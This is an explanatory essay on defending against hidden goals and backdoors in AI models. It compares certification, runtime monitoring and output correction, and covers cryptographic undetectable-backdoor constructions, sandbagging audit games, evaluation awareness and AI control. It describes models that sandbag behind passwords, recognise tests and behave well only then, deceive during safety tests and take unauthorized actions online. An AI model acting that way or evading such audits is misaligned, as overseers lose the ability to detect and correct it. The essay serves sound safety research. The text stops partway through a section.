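# Which defense against hidden goals AI oversight needs: certifying the model, catching misbehavior or correcting outputs

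## Backdoors, hidden goals and three aims of defense

Developers of AI models learn how a model behaves mainly by running it. They train it on many examples, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes) until its outputs score well, and then test it on new examples before putting it to use. Good test results are much stronger evidence about inputs that resemble the tests than about an input that almost never comes up.

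Computer security researchers have long worried about such inputs, because an attacker can tamper with a model so that it fails only on them. AI safety researchers worry that a similar pattern could arise without an attacker. Training might give a model a *hidden goal*, an aim its developers did not intend and do not know about, which guides its behavior in some situations. Much of the work on defending against hidden goals borrows from work on tampering, so this section covers tampering first.

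### Backdoors and triggers

A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain rare inputs and normally on the rest. A *trigger* is an input, or a cue in an input, that sets off the different behavior. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) gives a secret password as an example of a trigger for a language model.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with an example in which the US Internal Revenue Service buys a model to screen tax filings from a company called Eve, because it lacks the expertise to build one. Filings that the model marks as suspicious go to a human auditor, and the agency approves the rest without further review. The model is right on 90% of filings sampled at random, as the agency required, but Eve has built in a backdoor. Eve could keep a secret list of favored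 people whose filings always pass, and another of disfavored people whom the agency will very probably audit. Or Eve could sell a tax evasion service. For every possible filing, some tiny alteration, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", makes the model pass it, and only Eve holds the secret key needed to find that alteration.

The agency's accuracy test is nearly useless against either scheme. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, write the condition down exactly. Let f be the original model, f\* the backdoored one, D the distribution from which ordinary inputs come, and x\* the trigger. The backdoor is valid at tolerance ε if

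Pr[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

Suppose ε is one in a million and the agency checks 10,000 random filings. The chance that the two models differ on even one of them is at most about 1%. If they do differ on one, that error will be among roughly a thousand ordinary errors, since the model is wrong a tenth of the time. Looking inside the model may not help either, because cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no defender with realistic computing power can find, even with full access to the model.

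### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, introduced the term *deceptive alignment* for the possibility that a model behaves well in training in order to be free to act on a different goal later. ("Alignment" is the property of pursuing the goals that the developers intended.)

Their toy example is an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent has learned a different objective, which is to reach corner B on as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B on the first run, training rewrites its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training leaves its objective alone, and it can go to B on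 the remaining three. An agent whose only objective is B therefore does better by going to A during training, when its behavior looks just like that of an agent whose objective is A.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the agent knows all of these facts. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's goal must extend beyond the next update to its parameters. The model must be able to represent that training is selecting for some objective, and have some idea which one. And it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. If its goal doesn't extend past the next update, the model has no reason to protect that goal and will act on it at once, which lets training correct it. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether these conditions can hold is a separate question from whether they are likely to.

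Some of this looks less remote than it did in 2019. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, which makes testing before deployment less reliable. A deceptively aligned model would need this ability, but having it does not show that a model has a hidden goal. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a UK evaluation in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions online. Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, holds in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that scheming is no longer confined to thought experiments. He uses "scheming" for models that knowingly deceive humans to pursue their own goals while concealing their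 capabilities and intentions. Deception during a test does not show that a model concealed a goal throughout training.

### How far the two problems correspond

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on alignment, compared the two problems in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. A *robustly aligned* model keeps behaving well outside training. A deceptively aligned model stops cooperating when it receives a *defection trigger*, an input with clues that the model is no longer in training.

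| Deceptive alignment | Backdoors |
|---|---|
| Robustly aligned model | Original model |
| Deceptively aligned model | Backdoored model |
| Defection trigger | Backdoor trigger |

In both columns, the first two entries behave almost identically on typical inputs and very differently on the trigger. Defection triggers should also be rare in training, because if a deceptively aligned model misbehaved often there, training would have many chances to correct the behavior, and it would disappear.

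The main weakness of the correspondence is that ordinary training, not an adversary, produces the deceptively aligned model. Eve chose the backdoor and its trigger and tried to hide both, but a training process does none of this. Treating a hidden goal as a backdoor therefore means treating training as an attacker, which Hilton describes as a worst-case assumption.

The assumption is too pessimistic in some respects. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the precise cryptographic constructions that make a backdoor impossible to find. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense, since people find networks so hard to read. The developer can also observe the whole training process and its data, while the tax agency can't see what went on at Eve.

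In other respects the assumption is too generous to the defender. An attacker with no constraints always wins, so any positive result has to constrain the attacker, and ARC's formal game between attacker and defender does this by choosing the trigger at random. Defection triggers depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation, not on chance, so a defense that relies on a random trigger may rely on a condition that doesn't hold in the case people care about. A hidden goal could also show itself gradually, over many actions that each look harmless, rather than in one glaring response to one input.

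So a proof that no defense works against an attacker does not rule out a defense against hidden goals that arise from training. A defense that beats a restricted attacker may still fail on a model with a hidden goal.

### Three aims, by what goes in and what comes out

A defender with a suspect model can pursue three different aims, which are easiest to tell apart by their inputs and outputs.

| Aim | What goes in | What comes out |
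|---|---|---|
| Certification | A model | A verdict on the model |
| Runtime detection | A model and one input | A verdict on that input |
| Output correction | A model and one input | A usable output, with no verdict |

*Certification* means showing before deployment, without reference to any particular input, that a model has no backdoor or hidden goal. *BackFlush* (2026), a proposal for defending language models, includes a detection function of roughly this kind. The function takes the suspect model, a clean model for comparison and some probe data, and returns 1 if the suspect model is backdoored and 0 if it isn't. A 0 is the harder result to justify for certification, because it has to mean that the model has no backdoor, not just that the method found none.

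*Runtime detection* means judging whether a model in use is misbehaving on a particular input or in a particular action. ARC calls this dynamic detection and contrasts it with static detection, where the defender gets only the model.

*Output correction* means replacing a model's outputs, or the model itself, with a cleaned version without deciding whether a backdoor was present. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish *local mitigation*, which takes one input and returns the label a clean model would give it, from *global mitigation*, which returns an entire clean model. Local mitigation can take much less computation because it doesn't require computing the rest of the clean model.

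The backdoor literature groups defenses slightly differently. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates "model-level detection" from "input-level defense", and the input-level group contains two different kinds of tool. RAP detects poisoned inputs at runtime by measuring how robust the model's response is. ONION looks for out-of-place words that might be triggers, so that the defender can remove them before the model reads the text, which is partway to correction. A single system can also pursue more than one aim. The defense in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) first detects inputs that contain a trigger and then produces a model without the backdoor, but the paper lists detection and removal as separate goals, and a defender could achieve either one without the other.

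### One sabotaged request in ten million

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, a model that writes and edits software on its own. The agent handles ten million requests and does honest work on all but one. In that request, some cue indicates that the code will go into a payment system without review, and the agent leaves a security hole in the login check.

The volume is realistic. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task) over five months, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. Ordinary testing would be very unlikely to expose the agent in the example. A trial of 100,000 requests drawn from the same stream has about a 1% chance of including the one that matters, and no chance if the cue exists only in deployment.

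With certification, the first aim, the company examines the agent before it handles any requests. If the method works, the company finds that the agent has a hidden goal and does not deploy it, so the sabotage never happens. The company may still not know which request would have triggered the sabotage or what the agent would have done. Had the agent been honest, a trustworthy certificate would have covered all ten million requests and every later one. A mistaken certificate would have made the company more confident in the agent on all of those requests, despite its hidden goal.

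With runtime detection, the company deploys the agent and gets ten million verdicts. If the monitor works, one of them is an alarm on the payment request. The company then has the request, the faulty code and the time it happened, and it knows that the model misbehaves under at least one set of circumstances. Each of the other verdicts applies only to its own request and doesn't establish how the model will handle the next one. A monitor that wrongly flags one honest request in a thousand would also raise about 10,000 false alarms alongside the real one. The OpenAI system reviews an interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, so an alarm can arrive after the code has run.

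Output correction can give the company usable code without revealing whether the agent has a hidden goal. Each request goes through a procedure that consults the agent and returns code. If the procedure works, the company gets ten million usable outputs, including code for the payment system with a sound login check. It does not learn that one of these outputs would have been sabotage or that the agent has a hidden goal, and it would have ended up in the same position with an honest agent.

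The company generally could not reach a verdict by comparing the agent's own code with the corrected code, because two honest programmers given the same task write different code and mismatches would turn up everywhere. The formal version has the same gap. Goldwasser and colleagues promise labels that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. They do not promise the label that the untampered model would have given, so a disagreement between the supplied model's label and the corrected one could be an ordinary error. The runtime detector that Christiano and colleagues analyze is meant to predict what the original model would have answered, so a mismatch there is grounds for an alarm.

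### Access, test models, control and safety cases

A defender's options depend on its access to the model. *Black-box access* lets the defender only query the model and observe its outputs, while *white-box access* lets it inspect the model's weights (its parameters) and code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to the training data, methods and documentation. The tax agency might well have white-box access to the model it bought and still know nothing about how Eve made it. Christiano and colleagues assume a white-box defender, whereas the correction methods of Goldwasser and colleagues need only black-box access.

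Nobody has a collection of models with confirmed natural hidden goals, so researchers test detection and removal methods on *model organisms*, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviors. Model organisms share the weakness of the backdoor analogy, because a flaw that arose by itself might look different inside the model from one that somebody put there on purpose.

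*AI control* means deploying a model under safeguards meant to hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* compares this to how security-minded companies handle staff. They cannot be sure that no employee is compromised, so they arrange things to stay secure even if some are. Runtime detection is a large part of control, but developers can also restrict the model's access or give the riskier steps to a weaker model that they have more reason to trust.

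Finally, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the practice was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) breaks a safety case into an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective must be an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough", rather than a description of the work done, such as "we tested it with the best available techniques". For the coding agent, the scope might be the company's own software under its current review rules, and an argument that holds there could fail once the agent starts writing code for customers. For AI, the hard part is providing the evidence. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research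 Priorities*, judge that techniques for putting numerical bounds on unwanted behavior cannot yet give strong assurance about the most advanced systems.

### Three positions on what is needed

The case for certification is that a model with a hidden goal can pass any test of its behavior, so a developer must establish that the model has no such goal before deploying it.

Redwood Research holds that, for the first AIs that can substantially reduce the risk from later ones, it is enough if a scheming model either causes no catastrophe or is caught before it can cause one.

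According to the position that builds on the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, a defender who can correct a model's outputs does not need to find out whether anything is wrong with the model.

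## Certifying before deployment that a model has no hidden goals

The argument that developers need certification starts from harms that nobody can undo. If a model copies its own weights to a server outside the company's control, the company can't get them back, so an alarm ten minutes later hardly helps. The same alarm would help a great deal if the coding agent left a hole in a login check, because the company could still patch the code and reset the passwords.

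A capable model might also time its misbehavior. Suppose a company's safeguards fail on one occasion in a thousand. If a model misbehaves at random times, the company will almost always catch it. But a model that can tell when the safeguards are weak, say because a monitor is down or a reviewer has stopped reading carefully, can misbehave only then, and safeguards that work the other 99.9% of the time won't stop it.

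Even one failure may be too many. Suppose each of the agent's ten million requests has an independent one-in-a-million chance of leading to an irreversible act that nobody stops. The company should then expect about ten such acts, and its chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 22,000.

A model without a hidden goal can still make mistakes, but it isn't waiting for a chance to cause harm, so a trustworthy certificate would deal with all three worries at once. It is less clear whether developers should require one. The argument for requiring a certificate is weaker if the model knows little about the safeguards, or if irreversible harm takes many steps and each step gives the company another chance to notice. The argument also doesn't establish that anyone can issue such a certificate. If nobody can, a developer who accepts the argument has to leave the model unused, which is a much harder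 policy to follow than testing the model before deployment.

Developers already run some checks before using a model. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Such a check comes closer to certification the more strongly a clean result indicates that the model has no hidden goals.

### What a clean search is worth

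An auditor who finds a hidden goal can point to it and stop searching, but finding nothing is evidence that the model has no hidden goal only to the extent that the search would have found one if it existed.

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a hidden goal, and let s be the chance that the search finds the goal if there is one. Assume for simplicity that the search never accuses an honest model. If it finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal falls to

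p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a search finds none. If the search would detect nine in ten hidden goals, the probability falls to about 1.1%. If it would detect only two in ten, the probability falls only to 8.2%, which is too high to certify the model.

So nearly everything depends on s, which is hard to estimate because nobody has a collection of naturally occurring hidden goals to practice on. In the worst case, no feasible test can distinguish flawed models from clean ones, and cryptographers have shown how to build flawed models that are this hard to detect. A test that flags flawed and clean models equally often leaves the probability of a flaw at p, however long the auditor spends on it.

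### A backdoor made from a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines what it means for a backdoor in a classifier to be undetectable. Let Train be an honest training procedure that returns a classifier with answers +1 and −1. A backdoor consists of two algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor returns a tampered classifier h̃ and a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ with the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the classifier.

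The definition comes in two strengths: *black-box undetectability* holds against a tester with black-box access, and *white-box undetectability* against one with white-box access.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use digital signatures for the black-box version. The holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public verification key. Without the signing key, forging a signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen valid signatures on many other messages.

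In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm trains an ordinary classifier and then adds a signature checker.

1. It treats each application as a message m together with a candidate signature z. The signature could sit in the least significant digits of the numbers on the form.
2. It checks whether z is a valid signature of m.
3. If the signature is invalid, the classifier gives its ordinary answer. If it is valid, the checker overrides the classifier and gives whatever answer the firm wants.

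The firm can now sell approvals. For each paying customer it computes a signature and tells the customer which digits to change.

No amount of querying exposes this tampering. If a tester without the signing key found an input on which the tampered classifier and the original differ, that input would have to contain a valid signature. The tester would therefore have forged a signature, which the scheme makes infeasible. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert). Most of cryptography would also fail without them.

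This guarantee applies only to testers who can do no more than query the model. The construction in the 2022 paper does not hide the signature checker, so an auditor who inspected the model's internals might well notice it. The auditor still could not work out how to trigger the backdoor, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains, but finding a signature checker inside a loan classifier would be reason enough to refuse to certify it.

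### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

The white-box constructions are a bigger threat to certification, but they apply to far fewer models. The main one applies to *random Fourier feature* networks, which have a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit i computes cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)), where gᵢ is a random vector and bᵢ a random offset. The network outputs the sign of a weighted sum of these cosines, and training adjusts only the weights in that sum.

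An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution. A dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Its samples look like a round Gaussian cloud from almost every direction, but along one secret direction they separate into evenly spaced layers. That direction provides the key. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every unit changes sign, which also flips the weighted sum and the classifier's answer.

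The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this, an auditor would have to distinguish the pancakes from the plain cloud, which is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems that underlie modern cryptography. This is true even if the auditor can see the training data and the random numbers.

Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover this backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also construct a similar backdoor for one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs). The trainer hides a direction along which the random weights vary slightly more than they should. Finding that direction is the *sparse PCA* problem, which researchers also believe to be hard.

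If an efficient procedure certifies 95% of honestly trained networks of this kind, it must also certify very nearly 95% of the backdoored ones. Otherwise it would be an efficient way to tell the two apart, which the proof rules out, even for methods that nobody has thought of yet. A certifier can avoid this limit only by having unrealistic computing power, by rejecting nearly all networks of this kind, honest or not, or by using information beyond the finished model.

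### Extensions to deep networks

One-hidden-layer networks with random weights have little in common with the models that companies deploy. When Quanta Magazine covered the work, it was still unknown whether the result would extend to deep networks, where training adjusts every layer and might erase a pattern in the initial random weights. Several papers have since partly answered the question.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) show that an attacker can put a white-box undetectable backdoor in any deep network, given a strong form of obfuscation. They assume that honest developers obfuscate every network before release to protect their intellectual property and training data. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same and runs about as fast but is very hard to understand. Sentences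 have no low-order digits to hold a signature, so they extend the method to language models with steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary text.

The drawback is that the honest models are obfuscated too. Strong obfuscation remains far too slow for practical use, and an auditor could reasonably refuse to certify any model obfuscated this way.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, work with more natural networks. They require the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, the later layers not to stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs to be whole numbers from a bounded range. The trainer obtains a vector z such that x and x + z give almost the same output for every input x, even though the two inputs are far apart. Nobody else can efficiently find any such pair.

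Their guarantee holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. The distributions of honest and backdoored models differ by roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no test can tell them apart by more than that margin. With hundredfold compression the margin is about 0.1, so the guarantee is strong only for networks that compress heavily. Such a strong guarantee is possible because honest networks of this type also contain these pairs, and the dishonest trainer differs in knowing one. This makes it hard to certify that a network has no strange inputs, but it bears less directly on hidden goals, since a hidden goal is a property of the model and doesn't depend on anyone outside holding a key.

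In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add backdoors to image classifiers that have already been trained. Their attack adds a sparse signal to some of the weights in the final layers and covers it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time and lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 points. Across nine combinations of architecture and dataset, three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from clean ones, where 0 is guessing.

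The proof compares the backdoored classifier with a noisy copy of the clean one. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that nobody would come across such a copy naturally. I think this objection limits what the theorem establishes, but an auditor still has to decide whether to reject every model whose weights look a little noisy.

A network that distinguishes two classes must already contain internal directions that separate them. Eggen and colleagues' attack strengthens one of these directions instead of adding foreign structure. It works on two common image architectures, ResNet and the Vision Transformer, and five standard defenses failed to neutralize it without making the model unusable. The researchers conjecture that the attack is undetectable but do not prove it.

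| Result | Models covered | What the auditor has | What undetectability rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random features | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated deep networks and language models | Weights | Strong obfuscation and one-way functions |
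| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | Nothing unproved |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers, against noisy copies | Weights | Sparse PCA |
| Eggen and colleagues | Two common image architectures | Weights | A conjecture |

None of these proofs covers a large language model trained in the usual way and handed over without obfuscation. Still, the trend is discouraging for anyone hoping to certify an untrusted supplier's model by studying its weights.

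### Training is not a cryptographer

The cryptographic results apply much less when a developer checks its own model for hidden goals, which is the usual case, because ordinary training doesn't hide a key and the developer can watch it happen. ARC notes that its own hard-to-detect construction is easy to detect for a defender who has the attacker's key. Training records might similarly help a developer detect a hidden goal, although nobody has yet shown how to use them this way.

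A theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports part of this reply. The theorem covers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on the training examples. Let V be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies examples labeled according to V, and training produces a model that misbehaves on x almost exactly when V(x) = 1.

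Anyone can then predict V by running the trained model and checking whether it misbehaves, so the training procedure has learned V from the labeled examples. Training therefore can't install a V that is encrypted so well that no efficient procedure can learn it. A defender with equally many labeled examples can recover any V that training did install by running the same procedure.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the key was a single secret position, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. The theorem doesn't cover the earlier undetectable backdoors because their attackers tamper with the random numbers or write the weights directly.

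The theorem is of limited use to a certifier because the defender needs correctly labeled examples of triggers, and a developer who had those would already know that something was wrong. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The theorem also assumes that labels in the training data specify the rule, but a hidden goal might come from how the model generalizes to situations that no label covered. The reply therefore removes a reason to think certification is impossible but doesn't provide a method for it.

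### Proofs of honest training

If a client can't detect tampering in the finished model, the trainer may be able to prove that none took place. The MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describe two ways to do this. In the first, the trainer attaches a *zk-SNARK*, a short proof that a computation followed the agreed steps, which the client can check without seeing the private details. The second suits a client with private training data. The client and trainer compute the model jointly without seeing each other's inputs, using a protocol that prevents the trainer from departing from the agreed algorithm.

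The proof also has to cover the random numbers. In the random-feature construction, the trainer runs the right algorithm on the right data, so a proof that left out the randomness would succeed despite the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one is honest.

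Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, which is a serious obstacle given the size of current models. The method also requires an agreed procedure to check the trainer against. A client who knows exactly which algorithm to run and only lacks the computers has one, but a client who is paying for expertise, like the tax agency, does not.

A proof of honest training establishes only that a model came from a particular algorithm, dataset and source of randomness. If honest training on that data produces a model with a hidden goal, the proof is still valid. Bad data can also go undetected, because the protocols bind the trainer to the algorithm but don't verify that the data is sound. The proof can rule out a saboteur in the training process, so an auditor can stop worrying about deliberate cryptographic constructions, but the auditor still has to look for goals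 that arose without sabotage.

### What auditors have found

To estimate how well auditors can find hidden goals, researchers run games in which one group builds a flawed model and another tries to find the flaw. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a 2025 game in which the model's hidden objective was reward hacking (scoring well by means the developers did not intend). The researchers had trained the model to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench*, three of the four teams found it.

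That result is encouraging evidence that auditors can find hidden goals. We learn much less from it about how often they would wrongly accuse an honest model, because the game included no honest models built to look suspicious.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners included such models in a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The game was about *sandbagging*, where a model conceals what it can do. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability unless the input contained a "password". Oak's password was two-space indentation in the description of its tools, and it underperformed on hacking exercises when the description used the usual four spaces. The other three models were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double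 negatives or switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes (simple classifiers that check a model's internal activations for signs of deception). It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

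| Model | Truth | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model in five correctly in the first phase and two in five in the second. It concluded in its first report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was a saboteur, so a real certification process that followed this report would have approved it and rejected every honest model.

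These numbers are tentative because they come from one blue team and only a few models. The red team also trained the sandbagging in directly, which may make it harder to find than sandbagging that arises by accident. The blue team ran out of time, and later analysis suggests that with more training runs it would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew. But some false alarms would have been hard to avoid, because training that restores a sandbagger's hidden ability sometimes improves an honest model too.

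*AuditBench* replaces the human team with an AI agent, so the game can be repeated many times. Its main models are all built from Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Further training taught the models not to confess. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length and then submits ten guesses at the hidden behavior. A run succeeds if any guess is right.

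With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than the best tools of this kind. Success also depended heavily on how the model was trained. Across all tools, it averaged 51.3% on models that learned their behavior from documents describing it and received the milder training against confession, but 22.2% on models that learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training.

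Some of the hidden behaviors resemble triggers. One model gave only positive feedback to people who identified themselves as Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this. When the agent had the model write the *user's* side of many conversations, the model repeatedly generated users from Anthropic. The agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

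By the earlier formula, a clean result from the best tool would lower the chance of a hidden behavior from 10% to roughly 4.5%. At the average detection rate on the hardest models, the chance would fall only to about 8%. Both figures are generous because they assume no false alarms, and an agent that submits ten guesses about a model with one planted behavior is bound to make some. The agent also knew that there was something to find. On the other hand, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small and already dated model, and a stronger one might do much better. Nobody knows which of the benchmark's training methods most resembles the way a hidden goal would form naturally.

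### Reconstructing the trigger

Another approach is to recover the trigger itself from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft to do this. Backdoored language models tend to memorize the examples that gave them the backdoor, so the right prompts can make them leak pieces of the trigger. A trigger in the input also produces unusual patterns in the model's outputs and in its attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier words affect the next one). The scanner collects leaked text, picks out recurring fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these patterns.

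*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. At that detection rate, a clean scan would lower the probability from 10% to about 1.3%, far better than any of the audits above. However, 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner also looks mainly for fixed triggers, so it may miss a trigger that varies or depends on context. A hidden goal would probably have such a trigger, and the model may have no memorized examples of it to leak, because nobody wrote any.

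Researchers have had less success finding triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", than triggers that are a particular string. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, made the problem easier by assuming that the auditor already knows what the bad behavior is and only needs to find when it occurs. Their methods recovered triggers from models with toy backdoors but still failed in more realistic settings.

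A method may also find the general area of a trigger without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a public copy of a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave on a cue, in this case the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method suggested roleplay as an archaic character. Clues like these could justify a closer look at a model, but they are much less useful for clearing one, because an auditor who tried all the suggestions without effect might conclude that the model was fine.

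### Models that recognize a test

All of the detection rates above come from models that had no particular plan for dealing with an auditor. The detection rate s is lower for a model that can recognize a test and has a reason to behave well during it. Suppose a behavioral search would find 90% of hidden goals in models that do not notice it, but models notice it nine times in ten and then behave well. The search now finds only 9% of hidden goals, and a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 9.2%, instead of to 1.1%. Good behavior during a test is then much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden goal, though misbehavior is as informative as before.

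OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised six days after publication, cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh the lack of failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The revision also identifies which evaluations OpenAI built after training, which is useful because a model may have learned to recognize tests that resemble its training.

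Apollo Research also tested GPT-6 Astra. According to the publication Transformer, Apollo found higher rates of evaluation awareness and therefore did not treat the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence in either direction. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The model's good behavior in these tests therefore can't do much to show that it lacks a hidden goal, though neither statement is evidence that it has one.

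Measuring a model's awareness of being tested is also difficult. One sign OpenAI tracks is "verbalized metagaming", where the model reasons in its chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) about how it will be graded. Counting these cases would miss a model that recognized a test without writing that down. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is also much harder to monitor than before, and the model has some control over what appears there.

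Auditors can try to rely less on how the model chooses to behave by reading its internal activations, or by training it and seeing what changes. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But this worked because the auditors knew which tasks to test and what a correct answer looked like. With a hidden goal, they may not know what situation would trigger it or what the model would do there, in which case they have no demonstration to train on.

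## Formal results on detecting a trigger at runtime

An auditor who examines a model before deployment doesn't know which input would trigger misbehavior. A runtime detector has an advantage because, if the model is about to misbehave, the defender already has the input that triggers it. Christiano and colleagues worked out how much this helps, which depends on how much computing power the defender has and on an assumption about where the trigger comes from.

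### The game, move by move

The paper treats detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. Each model is a function that outputs 0 or 1, which ARC describes as reading a model's output one bit at a time. The functions come from a class F, such as the decision trees with at most a thousand leaves.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original function f from F.
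2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x\*, chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin flip decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting f wins, and so does rejecting f\*.

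The defender gets a complete description of the function and can try it on any number of ordinary inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so a useful method needs a confidence above 1/2.

For the coding agent, f would be an honest agent, f\* the saboteur and x\* the payment request.

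### Why the order of the moves matters

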